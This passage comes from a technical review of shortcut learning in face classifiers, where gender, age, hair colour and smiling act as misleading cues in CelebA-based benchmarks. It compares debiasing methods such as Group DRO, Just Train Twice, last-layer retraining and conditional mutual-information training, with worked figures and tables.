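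The images used to train the age classifier could also matter. Alvi's method allows these to come from a second dataset, and the paper does not specify which images were used here. If they included older women and young men, the network had access to faces that EB1 lacks. The two groups also cleaned their data differently, and Alvi and colleagues gave rarer classes more weight in the loss. Neither paper varies these factors separately, so the cause remains uncertain.

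### Predicting age with gender as the cue

Kim and colleagues then swapped the roles, making age the target attribute and gender the incidental one. The table gives the percentage of age predictions that were correct. These scores are not comparable with those for gender, because age has more than two possible answers, so guessing would be right much less than 50% of the time.

| Method | Trained on EB1, tested on EB2 | Trained on EB1, general test | Trained on EB2, tested on EB1 | Trained on EB2, general test |
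|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 54.30 | 77.17 | 48.91 | 61.97 |
| Alvi's method, re-implemented | 66.80 | 75.13 | 64.16 | 62.40 |
| Kim's method | 65.27 | 77.43 | 62.18 | 63.04 |

Both methods raise accuracy on the flipped sets by 11 to 15 points but barely change the general scores. Assuming the same test mix as before, this is because accuracy on aligned images falls. For networks trained on EB2, it drops from about 90% to 65% with Kim's method and to 59% with Alvi's.

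Kim and colleagues suspect that the attributes themselves limited the gains on faces. In another of their experiments, the target was a handwritten digit and the incidental attribute was its colour. A digit's colour is unrelated to its identity, so removing information about colour can only help. Age and gender are not independent in a face, so removing information about one may remove evidence of the other. They conclude that it is necessary to understand how an incidental attribute relates to the target before trying to remove it.

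Human judgements of age also clearly depend on gender. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) examined comparisons in which crowdworkers had picked the older of two faces. It used the relabelled sample described above, reduced to 2,403 women and 2,403 men with the same ages. The workers systematically judged women to be younger than men of equal age. The cause could be the faces, the photographs or the workers' expectations.

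How much accuracy a classifier loses when information is removed also depends on the training images. When Alvi and colleagues trained an age classifier on their ordinary cleaned data, which includes men and women of all ages, it tended to underestimate women's ages and overestimate men's. Removing gender information brought the predictions for men and women closer together and lowered accuracy only from 78.9% to 78.1%, counting a prediction as right if it was at most one age band off. They also removed information about age, head pose and ancestral origin from a gender classifier, and its accuracy stayed at 99%. The large losses on EB1 and EB2 are therefore probably due more to the complete correlation between age and gender in those sets than to any unavoidable link between the two.

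### Later results on the same split

Several groups have since tried other methods on Kim's sets, again with gender as the target:

- *Learning Unbiased Representations via Mutual Information Backpropagation* (2020) estimates the mutual information between features and age with a separate network and trains the features to reduce it.
- Tartaglione, Barbano and Grangetto (2021), in *EnD*, push apart the features of people in the same age band and pull together those of people who share a gender but not an age band.
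- Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Bias-Invariant Representation by Cross-Sample Mutual Information Minimization*, look for traces of age across different images, not only within each one.
- Barbano, Tartaglione and Grangetto (2022), in *Unsupervised Learning of Unbiased Visual Representations*, do without age labels. They train a standard network, sort the images into clusters by its features, and use the clusters in place of age bands in the EnD method.

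The table gives the percentage of images whose gender each network classified correctly.

| Method | Trained on EB1, tested on EB2 | Trained on EB1, general test | Trained on EB2, tested on EB1 | Trained on EB2, general test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training (2018) | 59.86 | 84.42 | 57.84 | 69.75 |
| Alvi's method, re-implemented (2018) | 63.74 | 85.56 | 57.33 | 69.90 |
| Kim and colleagues (2018) | 68.00 | 86.66 | 64.18 | 74.50 |
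| *Learning Unbiased Representations via Mutual Information Backpropagation* (2020) | 68.4 | 87.2 | 63.1 | 74.5 |
| Tartaglione and colleagues (2021) | 65.49 | 87.15 | 69.40 | 78.19 |
| Zhu and colleagues (2021) | 70.38 | 86.96 | 68.11 | 78.65 |
| Barbano and colleagues (2022) | 81.32 | 90.98 | 78.10 | 83.03 |

Some of the later gains in the table may come from differences in the network or its training. The three papers from 2021 and 2022 list exactly the same figures for standard training as Kim and colleagues, so they appear to have copied them. That baseline is not easy to reproduce. In the 2020 paper, a larger network, ResNet-50, trained in the standard way on the full sets, scored significantly higher than the published baseline. Cutting the training sets to 2,000 images then brought the baseline down to a comparable level.

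The 2020 paper also used a different general test set, with 22,468 images of people of all ages. That is exactly 20% of the cleaned dataset, so the test set seems to include the people in their thirties whom Kim and colleagues left out.

The highest scores, those of Barbano and colleagues, need another qualification because the researchers could pick the settings that worked best on images that conflicted with the training set. For a network trained on EB1, they used a quarter of EB2 to choose the settings and tested on the other three quarters, rotating until each quarter had served both purposes. They did the same with the two sets swapped. The networks never trained on the conflicting images, but someone who had only EB1 could not choose settings this way.

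Their method also beat the original EnD, which uses the age labels. They suggest that some of these labels are still wrong despite the cleaning, and that the clusters avoid the problem because they do not depend on the labels.

The calculation of aligned accuracy gives an impossible figure of about 101% for the EB2 network of Zhu and colleagues. Either the true mix of the test set differs slightly from the assumed one, or the two scores do not come from exactly comparable images. If 66% of the test set follows EB1's pattern instead of 68.2%, the figure falls to about 99%, and the figures for the two standard networks become about 97% and 93%. The mix of the test set would then still explain most of the difference between the two standard networks' general scores.

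*Partition-and-Debias* (2023) later made the age task harder by adding glasses as a second misleading cue alongside gender. It used an image-editing model to put glasses on some of the faces.

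## Hair colour and gender in CelebA

In the experiments on glasses and on age, gender was mostly the target attribute. In a widely used benchmark built on CelebA, blond hair is the target and gender is the misleading cue. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced this version, which uses CelebA's standard training images. These images fall into four groups.

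| Group | Training images | Share | Relation to the association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark-haired women | 71,629 | 44.0% | conflicting |
| Dark-haired men | 66,874 | 41.1% | aligned |
| Blond women | 22,880 | 14.1% | aligned |
| Blond men | 1,387 | 0.85% | conflicting |

"Dark-haired" means only that an image lacks the label for blond hair, so these groups also include people with grey hair.

A rule that called every woman blond and every man dark-haired would be right for only 55% of the training images, little better than guessing, because most women in CelebA are not blond. But 98% of the images of men show dark hair, compared with 76% of the images of women. A network can therefore lower its loss by treating a man's face as evidence against blond hair, which leads to errors on blond men.

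### Worst-group accuracy in place of a flipped set

A fully flipped test set would contain only blond men and dark-haired women, and a classifier's score on it would depend heavily on how many of each it had. The network from *Out of Spuriousity* is 98.9% accurate on both aligned groups, but 78.5% accurate on dark-haired women and 50.2% on blond men, so its score on a flipped set could fall anywhere between those last two figures.

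| Test set | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Matched, with the proportions of the training set | 89.5% |
| Balanced, with equal numbers from each group | 81.6% |
| Flipped, with the two conflicting groups in their natural proportions | 78.0% |
| Flipped, with equal numbers of blond men and dark-haired women | 64.4% |
| Blond men only | 50.2% |

Dark-haired women make up 98% of the conflicting images if the groups keep their natural proportions, so the failure on blond men barely affects the score. A flipped set with equal numbers of each group avoids this, but it would have only about 360 images because CelebA's test set contains only about 180 blond men. For a companion benchmark, Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto land or water backgrounds, which let them choose the size of each group. They could not produce more blond men for CelebA this way.

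Worst-group accuracy doesn't depend on the proportions of the four groups in the test set. Accuracy on any mix of the groups is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it can't be lower than the worst of them. A network with a worst-group accuracy of 50.2% will therefore score at least 50.2% on every matched, balanced or flipped set, apart from sampling variation. Its flipped score can be much higher, because that score also depends on the other conflicting group.

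Worst-group accuracy may be low even if the network does not use gender, because blond men may be harder to classify for other reasons, including wrong labels. If labellers had mistakenly marked just 0.5% of dark-haired men as blond, this would account for about 330 images, or almost a quarter of the "blond men" in the training set. The evidence for a shortcut is stronger when a change in training raises accuracy on blond men, because this shows that most of their images contain enough information to classify them correctly.

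### Resampling the groups

The simplest remedy is group resampling, which researchers also call reweighting or upweighting. Every training step draws images from the four groups with equal probability. Each blond man then appears about 29 times as often as in standard training, and about 52 times as often as each dark-haired woman. Half of the men and half of the women in the sampled training images are now blond, so gender no longer helps to predict hair colour. The method needs a gender label as well as a hair label for every training image.

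Subsampling achieves the same balance by discarding images. Keeping 1,387 images from each group would leave 5,548, or 3.4% of the training set. This would avoid repeating the images of blond men, but it would remove most of the images in the other three groups.

Sagawa and colleagues tested resampling with ResNet-50, a large network already trained on ImageNet. Resampling raised worst-group accuracy from 47.8% to 83.3% and lowered average accuracy from 94.9% to 92.9%. For every method, they tried several strengths of the ridge penalty and stopped training when worst-group accuracy on the validation images was highest. So even their figure for standard training depends on group labels, though only in the validation set.

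### Group DRO

Resampling fixes the weight of each group in advance, although some groups are harder to learn than others. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) adjusts the weights during training. Instead of the average loss over all images, it minimises the largest of the four group losses:

objective = maximum over groups of (average loss on the group)

The algorithm starts with a weight of 1/4 for each group and repeats three steps:

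1. Pick a group at random, draw images from it and compute the network's loss on them.
2. Multiply the group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a small step size. Then rescale the four weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Adjust the network to reduce the loss on these images, with a step proportional to the group's weight.

Suppose the loss is 0.1 on each aligned group, 0.3 on dark-haired women and 1.2 on blond men. With an exaggerated step size of 1, updating every group once would change their weights to 16%, 16%, 20% and 48%. The network would then learn most from its errors on blond men until their loss was no longer the highest. Group DRO needs the same labels as resampling, and training takes less than 5% longer than standard training.

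At first, Group DRO made no difference. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the training and test images in three settings.

| Setting | Standard, training images | Standard, test images | Group DRO, training images | Group DRO, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual penalty, 50 passes through the data | 99.9% | 41.1% | 100.0% | 41.1% |
| Ridge penalty 1,000 times as strong | 40.4% | 37.8% | 93.4% | 86.7% |
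| Only one pass through the data | 14.2% | 25.0% | 85.1% | 88.3% |

In the first setting, both networks fitted nearly every training image. Their loss was near zero in all four groups, so Group DRO, which minimises the largest group loss, had almost nothing left to reduce. Both networks misclassified more than half of the blond men in new images, so they must have memorised conflicting training images, as the network in the glasses experiment did.

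A strong penalty or a short training run prevents this memorisation but does not help standard training. A network that can no longer fit every image has to make some errors, and errors on blond men add little to the average loss because they make up only 0.85% of the images. Group DRO prevents the network from keeping its loss low this way, because blond men count as much as any other group.

Group DRO, tuned with the same search as resampling, reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.9%. Its average accuracy was 92.9%, two points lower than with standard training. That drop means about 400 more errors on CelebA's 19,962 test images, while the gain on blond men corrects only about 74 answers. Group DRO therefore makes more mistakes overall on people like those in CelebA, but it is the better choice for someone who wants similar accuracy for all groups or expects the mix of people to change.

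The researchers also ask whether fixed weights could replace the changing ones. They prove that such weights exist when the loss is convex, which roughly means that it has a single valley. For non-convex losses, which include those of neural networks, they construct an example in which no fixed weights lead to the best worst-case result.

Networks overfit small groups more, so Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of images in the group and C is a constant. With C = 1, this adds 0.027 for blond men and 0.004 for dark-haired women, so training gives more weight to the smaller group. With the strong ridge penalty, this correction raised worst-group accuracy slightly, from 86.7% to 87.8%.

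Group DRO can work with imperfect group labels. In another test, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with the label for lipstick and added four attributes that were meant to be irrelevant, such as glasses and smiling. Together with hair colour, these five attributes define 64 groups. The network still scored 78.9% on the worst of the four original groups, compared with 86.7% with the correct labels and 37.8% for standard training with the same penalty.

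### Just Train Twice

*Just Train Twice* (2021) avoids labelling the gender of every training image. It uses the errors of one network to guess which images need more weight:

1. Train a network in the standard way, but stop early.
2. Collect the training images that it misclassifies.
3. Train a second network on all the images, giving extra weight to those in the error set.

The method works if the first network relies on the shortcut, because its errors are then mostly conflicting images. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, calculate how strongly such errors point to conflicting images. Let ρ be the share of aligned images, and let the network's answers follow the incidental attribute in all but a share ε of cases. Then

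share of conflicting images among the errors = (1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)].

If 95% of the images are aligned and ε is 2%, conflicting images make up 5% of the training set but 72% of the errors.

The hair benchmark is less favourable because the association holds mainly for men. After one pass through the data, Sagawa's standard network misclassified about 14,200 training images (8.7%), including about 1,190 of the blond men (85.8%). Blond men thus made up about 8.4% of the errors, ten times their share of the training set. With such an error set, they could never account for more than 8.4% of the total weight, however much extra weight the errors received, whereas group resampling gives them 25%.

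In the comparison by Garg and colleagues, Just Train Twice has a worst-group accuracy of about 81% and an average accuracy of 88% on this benchmark. It comes close to group resampling on blond men but loses more average accuracy. Researchers still need group labels for the validation images to choose its settings.

### Retraining only the last layer

A network can fail on blond men even if its features contain enough information about hair colour, because the last layer, which adds up the evidence, may give too much weight to features related to gender. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) corrects only these weights:

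1. Train a network in the standard way.
2. Keep all layers except the last one fixed.
3. Take validation images with group labels and discard some until all four groups are the same size.
4. Fit a new last layer on the features of these images.

The validation part of CelebA has only about 180 blond men, so a balanced set contains a little over 700 images. Garg and colleagues report that this is enough to raise worst-group accuracy to 86.9%, with an average accuracy of 91.1%. The standard network must therefore have learned to detect hair colour well, even though it did not use it properly for blond men.

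DFR needs no gender labels for the training images if it uses the validation set in step 3. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also lists a version that retrains the last layer on training images. This version has many more blond men to learn from but reaches only 80.7%, possibly because the network has already fitted these images, so their features look clearer than those of new images and the last layer learns the wrong balance.

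Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, trace part of the problem to the ridge penalty on the last layer. A feature that varies widely between images needs only a small weight to have a large effect on the score. If direction k in the feature space has variance λ_k, and v_k measures how strongly that direction affects the score, then

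penalty = τ × Σ over directions of v_k² / λ_k,

where τ is the strength of the penalty. For the same effect on the score, a direction with a variance of 25 costs only a twenty-fifth as much as one with a variance of 1. If gender varies more than hair colour in the network's features, the penalty encourages the last layer to use gender.

Their remedy, whitening, transforms the features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. It doesn't require group labels or knowledge of the misleading cue. On CelebA, it significantly raised worst-group accuracy for a last layer fitted in the ordinary way. Adding it to DFR and two similar methods made no statistically significant difference on CelebA, probably because those methods had already reduced the reliance on high-variance features.

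### Results from 2026

Compared with Group DRO, newer methods have reduced the need for labels more than they have raised accuracy. The table covers classifiers trained on CelebA, and a later section discusses models that classify the same images without such training. Jo and colleagues report all the figures except those for neural classification trees (NCT), which come from Garg and colleagues.

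| Method | Gender labels for training images | Gender labels for validation images | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | no | no | 47.7% | 94.9% |
| NCT (2026) | no | no | 86.1% | 88.4% |
| LEIA (2026) | no | yes | 85.0% | 95.2% |
| POTER (2026) | no | yes | 90.4% | 91.2% |
| Group DRO (2019) | yes | yes | 89.3% | 92.6% |
| Progressive data expansion | yes | yes | 91.0% | 92.0% |

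POTER, the method of Jo and colleagues, weights individual images rather than whole groups. It first builds a reference set from labelled validation images, with more weight on the conflicting groups. For each hair colour, it then calculates the cheapest way to turn the distribution of training images into that of the reference images, where the cost depends on the distance between their features. Mathematicians call this an optimal transport problem. Its solution gives each training image a number f, which shows how much the total cost would rise if that image had more weight. The image's weight in training is proportional to

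e^(−f/τ),

where τ here controls how uneven the weights are. Images similar to the reference set have a low f and so a high weight. On average, a blond man gets 12.7 times the weight he has in standard training, and a dark-haired man gets 0.35 times. The network then trains once, in the ordinary way, with these weights.

POTER lost less accuracy than Group DRO when the researchers deliberately corrupted the hair labels. With 10% of the training labels flipped at random, worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3% to 66.9% for Group DRO, but only from 90.4% to 87.6% for POTER. With 30% flipped, it was 54.8% for Group DRO and 78.2% for POTER. Jo and colleagues argue that wrong labels cause high losses, so methods that emphasise high losses end up emphasising the errors. The group sizes make this worse, because flipping 10% of the labels turns about 6,700 dark-haired men into false "blond men", while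 only about 1,250 real ones keep the right label. If Group DRO forms its groups from the corrupted labels, most of the "blond men" group is mislabelled.

NCT does not use gender labels. It trains a network and then splits each hair colour into an "easy" branch for correctly classified images and a "hard" branch for errors. It trains a separate output for each branch and can repeat the split. For a new image, it predicts the hair colour of the branch with the highest output. After one split, the hard branch for blond hair contained 73.3% of blond men, so the errors helped to find this group. The hard branch for dark hair contained only 28.7% of dark-haired women, presumably because the first network had classified most of them correctly.

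Small differences in the table mean little, since one percentage point on the worst group is about two photographs. Baselines also vary between papers. Standard training scores 47.7% in Jo's comparison but 40.3% in Garg's, which takes many of its figures from earlier work. Neither effect comes close to explaining the gap of about 40 points between standard training and the best remedies.

### The reproducibility study

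Most of these results rely on a large dataset and enough labelled conflicting images to choose the settings. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) removed both advantages by using small training sets with very strong correlations and keeping those correlations in the validation sets. It compared Group DRO and DFR with three methods that use explanations of a network's decisions.

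The methods based on explanations generally did better. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) was the most consistent. It edits images until the classifier's prediction changes, then adds the edited images to the training set. It was also the only method compared that did not need group labels. The researchers tried to find the groups automatically by clustering maps of the image regions that influenced each decision, but this worked poorly for complex features and very small groups.

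Choosing the settings was unreliable. If a validation set contains ten blond men, a single photograph changes the accuracy on them by ten percentage points, so the settings that score best may do so by chance. The study does not directly contradict the high scores for Group DRO on the standard benchmark, because it used much less data and applied Group DRO to networks that had already learned the shortcut instead of using it from the start.

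### Why OoD-Bench shows almost no gain

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021) also used hair colour as the target and gender as the misleading cue in *OoD-Bench*. They rearranged CelebA into two training sets, which they call environments, and a balanced test set. The remedies they tested barely changed the score.

| Set | Blond men | Blond women | Dark-haired men | Dark-haired women | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
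| Training 1 | 462 | 11,671 | 11,671 | 462 | 96.2% |
| Training 2 | 924 | 11,209 | 11,209 | 924 | 92.4% |
| Test | 362 | 362 | 362 | 362 | 50% |

Standard training with ResNet-18 scored 87.2% on the test set and Group DRO scored 87.5%, a difference well within the margin of error. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) scored 85.4%. None of the 15 alternatives to standard training beat it by more than 0.3 points.

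IRM is meant to find features that have the same relationship with the target in every environment. A cue that predicts hair colour well in one training set and badly in another should lose its influence. But gender is a reliable cue in both training sets, and its reliability differs by less than four points, so the training data contain little evidence that the association could disappear.

Group DRO probably faced a similar obstacle. Ye and colleagues adapted their code from DomainBed, a collection of methods for training on several environments. DomainBed's version of Group DRO treats each environment as a group. If they kept this design, the method reweighted the two training sets rather than the four combinations of hair colour and gender. Even with all the weight on the second set, 92.4% of the images would be aligned. Sagawa's version can give the conflicting groups half of the weight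 or more.

The split also changes the proportions of the groups. Together, the two training sets contain every blond woman and all but one of the blond men from CelebA's training part, but only 22,880 dark-haired men and 1,386 dark-haired women. Blond people make up half of the images instead of 15%, so guessing "not blond" when the image is unclear no longer improves the network's accuracy. The share of men who are blond rises from 2.0% to 5.7%. Ye and colleagues have in effect subsampled the dark-haired groups. Subsampling is itself a remedy for such correlations, so standard training may already have had part of its benefit. But dark-haired women are now as rare as blond men, so hair colour is much more strongly associated with gender overall.

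The biggest difference could be in what the score measures. Ye and colleagues report average accuracy over the four test groups, not accuracy on the worst one. A network that classified only 48.8% of blond men correctly could still average 87.2% if it made no errors on the other three groups. A remedy could also raise accuracy on blond men by ten points and lower it on dark-haired men by ten points without changing the average. Ye and colleagues also chose the settings on images with the same balance as the test set, which may have narrowed the differences further.

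Some of the same methods did much better on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour predicts the label in training and the association reverses in the test. IRM scored 60.2% there, compared with 29.9% for standard training. A reversed test set leaves much more room for improvement than a balanced one.

Ye and colleagues conclude that current methods are still largely vulnerable to misleading correlations. Their scores support this for methods that must learn from the difference between two similar training sets, but provide much less evidence about Group DRO with labels for all four groups. Sagawa and colleagues tested that method and found that it improved accuracy on blond men by 41 points.

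## Smiling and gender at chosen correlation strengths

The hair benchmark uses the association between hair colour and gender already present in CelebA. An experimenter can instead set the strength of an association by selectively discarding images, then see how the errors change. Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021) did this with the labels "Male" and "Smiling" in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*. Their network predicts both attributes, so each can also be a misleading cue for the other.

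The smiling and gender labels are among the most reliable in CelebA, each with over 95% consistency in manual labelling according to *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025). Their natural association is weak. *Sampling Generative Networks* (2016) reports 17% smiling men, 31% smiling women, 25% unsmiling men and 27% unsmiling women. Funke's training sets reverse this pattern, so that most men smile and most women do not.

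### How to compute the group sizes

Funke and colleagues measure the strength of the association with the correlation coefficient c, which runs from −1 to 1. For two yes/no attributes it is

c = (smiling men × unsmiling women − smiling women × unsmiling men) / √(smiling × unsmiling × men × women),

where each term is a share of all images. For CelebA as a whole, this gives −0.13.

Many different sets of group sizes have the same c. The simplest choice is to let half of the images show men and half show smiles. Then c equals the share of aligned images minus the share of conflicting ones, so c = 0.8 means that 90% of the images are aligned. The group sizes follow in three steps:

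1. Give each aligned group a share of (1 + c)/4 and each conflicting group a share of (1 − c)/4.
2. Divide the number of available images in each group by that share. The smallest of the four results is the largest possible total.
3. Multiply this total by each share and draw that many images at random from each group.

The table gives rounded image counts for c = 0.8, calculated by applying the percentages above to the 162,770 images in CelebA's training set.

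| Group | Available | Share at c = 0.8 | Largest total it allows | Images kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling men (aligned) | 27,700 | 45% | 61,600 | 27,700 |
| Unsmiling women (aligned) | 43,900 | 45% | 97,600 | 27,700 |
| Smiling women (conflicting) | 50,500 | 5% | 1,010,000 | 3,100 |
| Unsmiling men (conflicting) | 40,700 | 5% | 814,000 | 3,100 |

The number of smiling men limits the size of the set, and the experimenter has to discard more than 100,000 images. Dropping the requirement of equal halves would allow a set of about 79,000 images with the same correlation, but 60% would show women, so a network could do better by guessing "woman" for unclear faces. For a flipped test set with c = −0.8, the shares swap and the number of unsmiling men becomes the limit.

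Because the selection steps keep as many images as possible, they leave about 111,000 training images at c = 0 but only 62,000 at c = 0.8. A network trained at the higher correlation could make some of its extra errors because it learned from fewer images.

Funke and colleagues describe keeping the maximum number of images for each correlation, but they report only 10,260 training images, so they must have started from part of CelebA or applied another limit. With equal halves and c = 0.8, each aligned group would contain 4,617 of those images and each conflicting group 513.

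### Errors at c = 0.8

The small network reduces a 64-by-64-pixel face image to ten numbers, five of which go to a gender classifier and five to a smiling classifier. Funke and colleagues trained it at correlations of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and tested each version on correlated, uncorrelated and anti-correlated images. Standard training did about as well as the remedy described below at low correlations, and a clear difference appeared only at medium and high ones.

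They also made confusion matrices, which show how often the network gives each answer for each true combination of attributes. At c = 0.8, the errors were concentrated in the two conflicting groups. On images in CelebA's natural proportions, the network with standard training misclassified 4% of smiling men and 4% of unsmiling women, but 29% of smiling women and 51% of unsmiling men.

The network may misclassify an unsmiling man as a woman because he does not smile, or as smiling because he is a man. The error rates presumably count an answer as wrong if either attribute is wrong.

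They also give a range for the average accuracy on the two attributes, since a wrong answer contains one or two wrong labels. The range is 92% to 96% on images with the training correlation, 78% to 89% on uncorrelated images, and 64% to 82% on images with the correlation reversed.

### Why removing all shared information fails

Kim's method for the film actors tried to remove all information about age from the features used to predict gender. The equivalent here would be to make the five gender numbers and the five smile numbers independent of each other. Funke and colleagues prove that this can't work without loss when the attributes are correlated in the training set.

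At c = 0.8, gender and smiling share 0.53 bits of information, because 90% of the men smile and 90% of the women do not. If the gender numbers identified gender perfectly and the smile numbers identified smiling perfectly, the two sets of numbers would also share 0.53 bits. Forcing them to share no information means at least one set must lose information about its own attribute.

In a simpler problem, x₁ and x₂ are noisy measurements of two quantities with a correlation of 0.8 in training, and the task is to estimate the first quantity. The last two columns give the share of the variation that the estimates explain.

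| Training | Estimate of the first quantity | Correlated data | Uncorrelated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.81x₁ + 0.14x₂ | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| No shared information | 1.07x₁ − 0.46x₂ | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| No shared information beyond the correlation | x₁ | 90.9% | 90.9% |

Standard training gives some weight to x₂ because it helps compensate for the noise in x₁. This shortcut stops helping when the correlation disappears. Removing all shared information overcorrects by giving x₂ a negative weight. The third estimate ignores x₂ and does equally well on both kinds of data.

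### Removing only the excess

To get the equivalent of the third estimate for faces, Funke and colleagues require the gender and smile numbers to be independent among images with the same label. The mathematical name for what they minimise is conditional mutual information. For gender, training works like this:

1. Take a batch of images and select only the men.
2. Keep each man's gender numbers and swap the smile numbers among the men at random.
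3. Train a second network, the discriminator, to tell the real combinations from the swapped ones.
4. Adjust the first network so that the discriminator fails, while keeping the gender and smile predictions accurate.
5. Do the same among the women.

The procedure then repeats among the smiling faces and among the unsmiling ones. If the network used a smile as evidence of being a man, smiling men would have more "male" gender numbers than unsmiling men. Swapping would break that link, and the discriminator could detect the change. Smiling can still be more common among men than among women, because the gender step never swaps numbers between a man and a woman.

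The table gives the percentage of wrong answers after training at c = 0.8. The group errors come from Funke and colleagues, and the errors on the three test sets are calculated from those group errors.

| Training | Smiling men | Unsmiling women | Smiling women | Unsmiling men | Matched (c = 0.8) | Uncorrelated (c = 0) | Flipped (c = −0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4 | 4 | 29 | 51 | 7.6 | 22.0 | 36.4 |
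| No shared information | 28 | 23 | 12 | 31 | 25.1 | 23.5 | 21.9 |
| Conditional method | 9 | 10 | 20 | 29 | 11.0 | 17.0 | 23.0 |

The conditional method lowers the flipped error by 13 points and raises the matched error by about three. With this method, unsmiling men are still about three times as likely as unsmiling women to be misclassified.

Removing all shared information gives the lowest error on the flipped set, 21.9%, but more than triples the error on the matched set. The resulting network has its lowest error on smiling women, one of the groups that conflict with the training association, much as the negative weight in the simpler problem would suggest. A low flipped error can therefore come from a network that has overcorrected.

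The conditional method needs labels for both attributes, though not on the same images. When the researchers removed some of the labels, it still beat the two alternatives under changed correlations. They warn that ignoring a correlation can reduce accuracy if it holds in the world as well as in the training set.

### Three kinds of shift in hair colour

Hu, Sang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data*, made gender the target and hair colour the incidental attribute, the reverse of the hair benchmark. They selected 9,600 CelebA images, with 1,200 men and 1,200 women for each of four hair colours (black, blond, brown and grey). They then split these images in three ways:

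- In the marginal shift, the networks train on people with black or blond hair and are tested on people with brown or grey hair. Hair colour says nothing about gender in either set.
- In the conditional shift, hair colour goes with gender in the training set, and the association reverses in the test set. This is a flipped test.
- The joint shift combines a change in the hair colours with a less extreme change in their association with gender.

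The table shows the percentage of correct gender predictions for six networks. The last row, calculated from the scores, is the rank correlation between the matched and shifted results. It would be 1 if the networks ranked in the same order in both and −1 if the order were reversed.

| Network | Marginal, matched | Marginal, shifted | Conditional, matched | Conditional, flipped | Joint, matched | Joint, shifted |
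|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 96.68 | 84.64 | 99.36 | 25.27 | 96.29 | 59.31 |
| AlexNet | 98.33 | 88.91 | 98.75 | 26.93 | 97.08 | 69.79 |
| VGG11 | 99.02 | 91.32 | 98.70 | 33.70 | 97.40 | 71.36 |
| DenseNet121 | 97.27 | 89.31 | 99.80 | 24.15 | 97.66 | 71.38 |
| SqueezeNet | 97.96 | 86.65 | 98.74 | 22.48 | 96.07 | 63.73 |
| ResNeXt50 | 97.85 | 86.04 | 99.41 | 37.52 | 97.27 | 70.31 |
| Average | 97.85 | 87.81 | 99.13 | 28.34 | 96.96 | 67.65 |
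| Rank correlation | | 0.66 | | −0.03 | | 0.94 |

Reversing the association lowered the networks' scores by 71 points on average. All of them fell well below 50%, so hair colour usually outweighed the rest of the face.

Accuracy fell 10 points under the marginal shift even though hair colour did not predict gender in training. Hu and colleagues suspect that networks pick up irrelevant features by accident, because training rarely finds the best possible solution. A simpler possible explanation is that people with grey hair are usually older, and the networks had probably seen few older faces. In either case, a network can lose accuracy on unfamiliar images without having learned a shortcut. When a flipped test introduces a new kind of face, some of the drop in accuracy may therefore not come from a shortcut.

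### Does the best matched score pick the best network?

For the conditional shift, the matched scores did not show which network would do best on flipped images. DenseNet121 came first on matched images but fifth on flipped ones, while VGG11 came last on matched images but second on flipped ones. The matched scores differ by only 1.1 points, so random variation in training could change their order, whereas the flipped scores differ by 15 points.

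The two rankings almost agree under the joint shift. Hu and colleagues conclude that matched scores can predict the order of networks when the shift is mild but not when it is extreme. They say the rankings barely agree under the marginal shift, but a rank correlation of 0.66 suggests moderate agreement. With only six networks, a correlation below about 0.89 could easily be due to chance, so the evidence is weak either way. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, a much larger comparison of 19 methods and more than 85,000 trained models, found that the best methods differed between datasets and kinds of shift.

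Hu and colleagues also varied the association between hair colour and gender over six levels. The networks' accuracy fell only slightly at first, then sharply at the most extreme levels. A test at one strength could therefore miss a failure that appears at a slightly higher one.

They also followed ResNet18 through its first 1,000 training steps under the conditional shift. The network learned the shortcut first. Very early on, it was right on 95% of the matched images and 20% of the flipped ones. After about 200 steps, it relied on the shortcut slightly less and its flipped score recovered a little, but that score never reached 50%.

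### A balanced model for comparison

None of these scores alone can show how well a network would have done on the same difficult images without the association in its training set. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) trained a second model to find out in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*. On CelebA, their method, OSCAR, uses blond hair as the target and gender as the incidental attribute.

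| Training set | Dark-haired women | Dark-haired men | Blond women | Blond men | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased model | 25 | 4,975 | 4,975 | 25 | 99.5% |
| Balanced model | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 1,374 | 56.3% |

The balanced set falls short of 10,000 images because CelebA has too few blond men. Both models use the same architecture and training procedure, and the researchers test them on the same balanced set. Hard or mislabelled images of blond men therefore lower both models' scores. If the biased model does much worse on these images, the cause must be its training set.

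The biased ResNet-50 classified only 20.8% of its worst group correctly, and the biased Inception V3 17.2%. The balanced models did substantially better. Worst-group accuracy rose when Achara and colleagues increased the number of images in each conflicting group from 25 to 500 and then in steps to 2,000.

The comparison does not fully isolate the shortcut, because the balanced model was trained on 55 times as many blond men and may have learned more about what they look like. A further training set with 4,975 women of each hair type and 25 men of each would help separate the two effects. It would contain just as few blond men, but gender would not predict hair colour.

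### Gender in the features and gender in the decision

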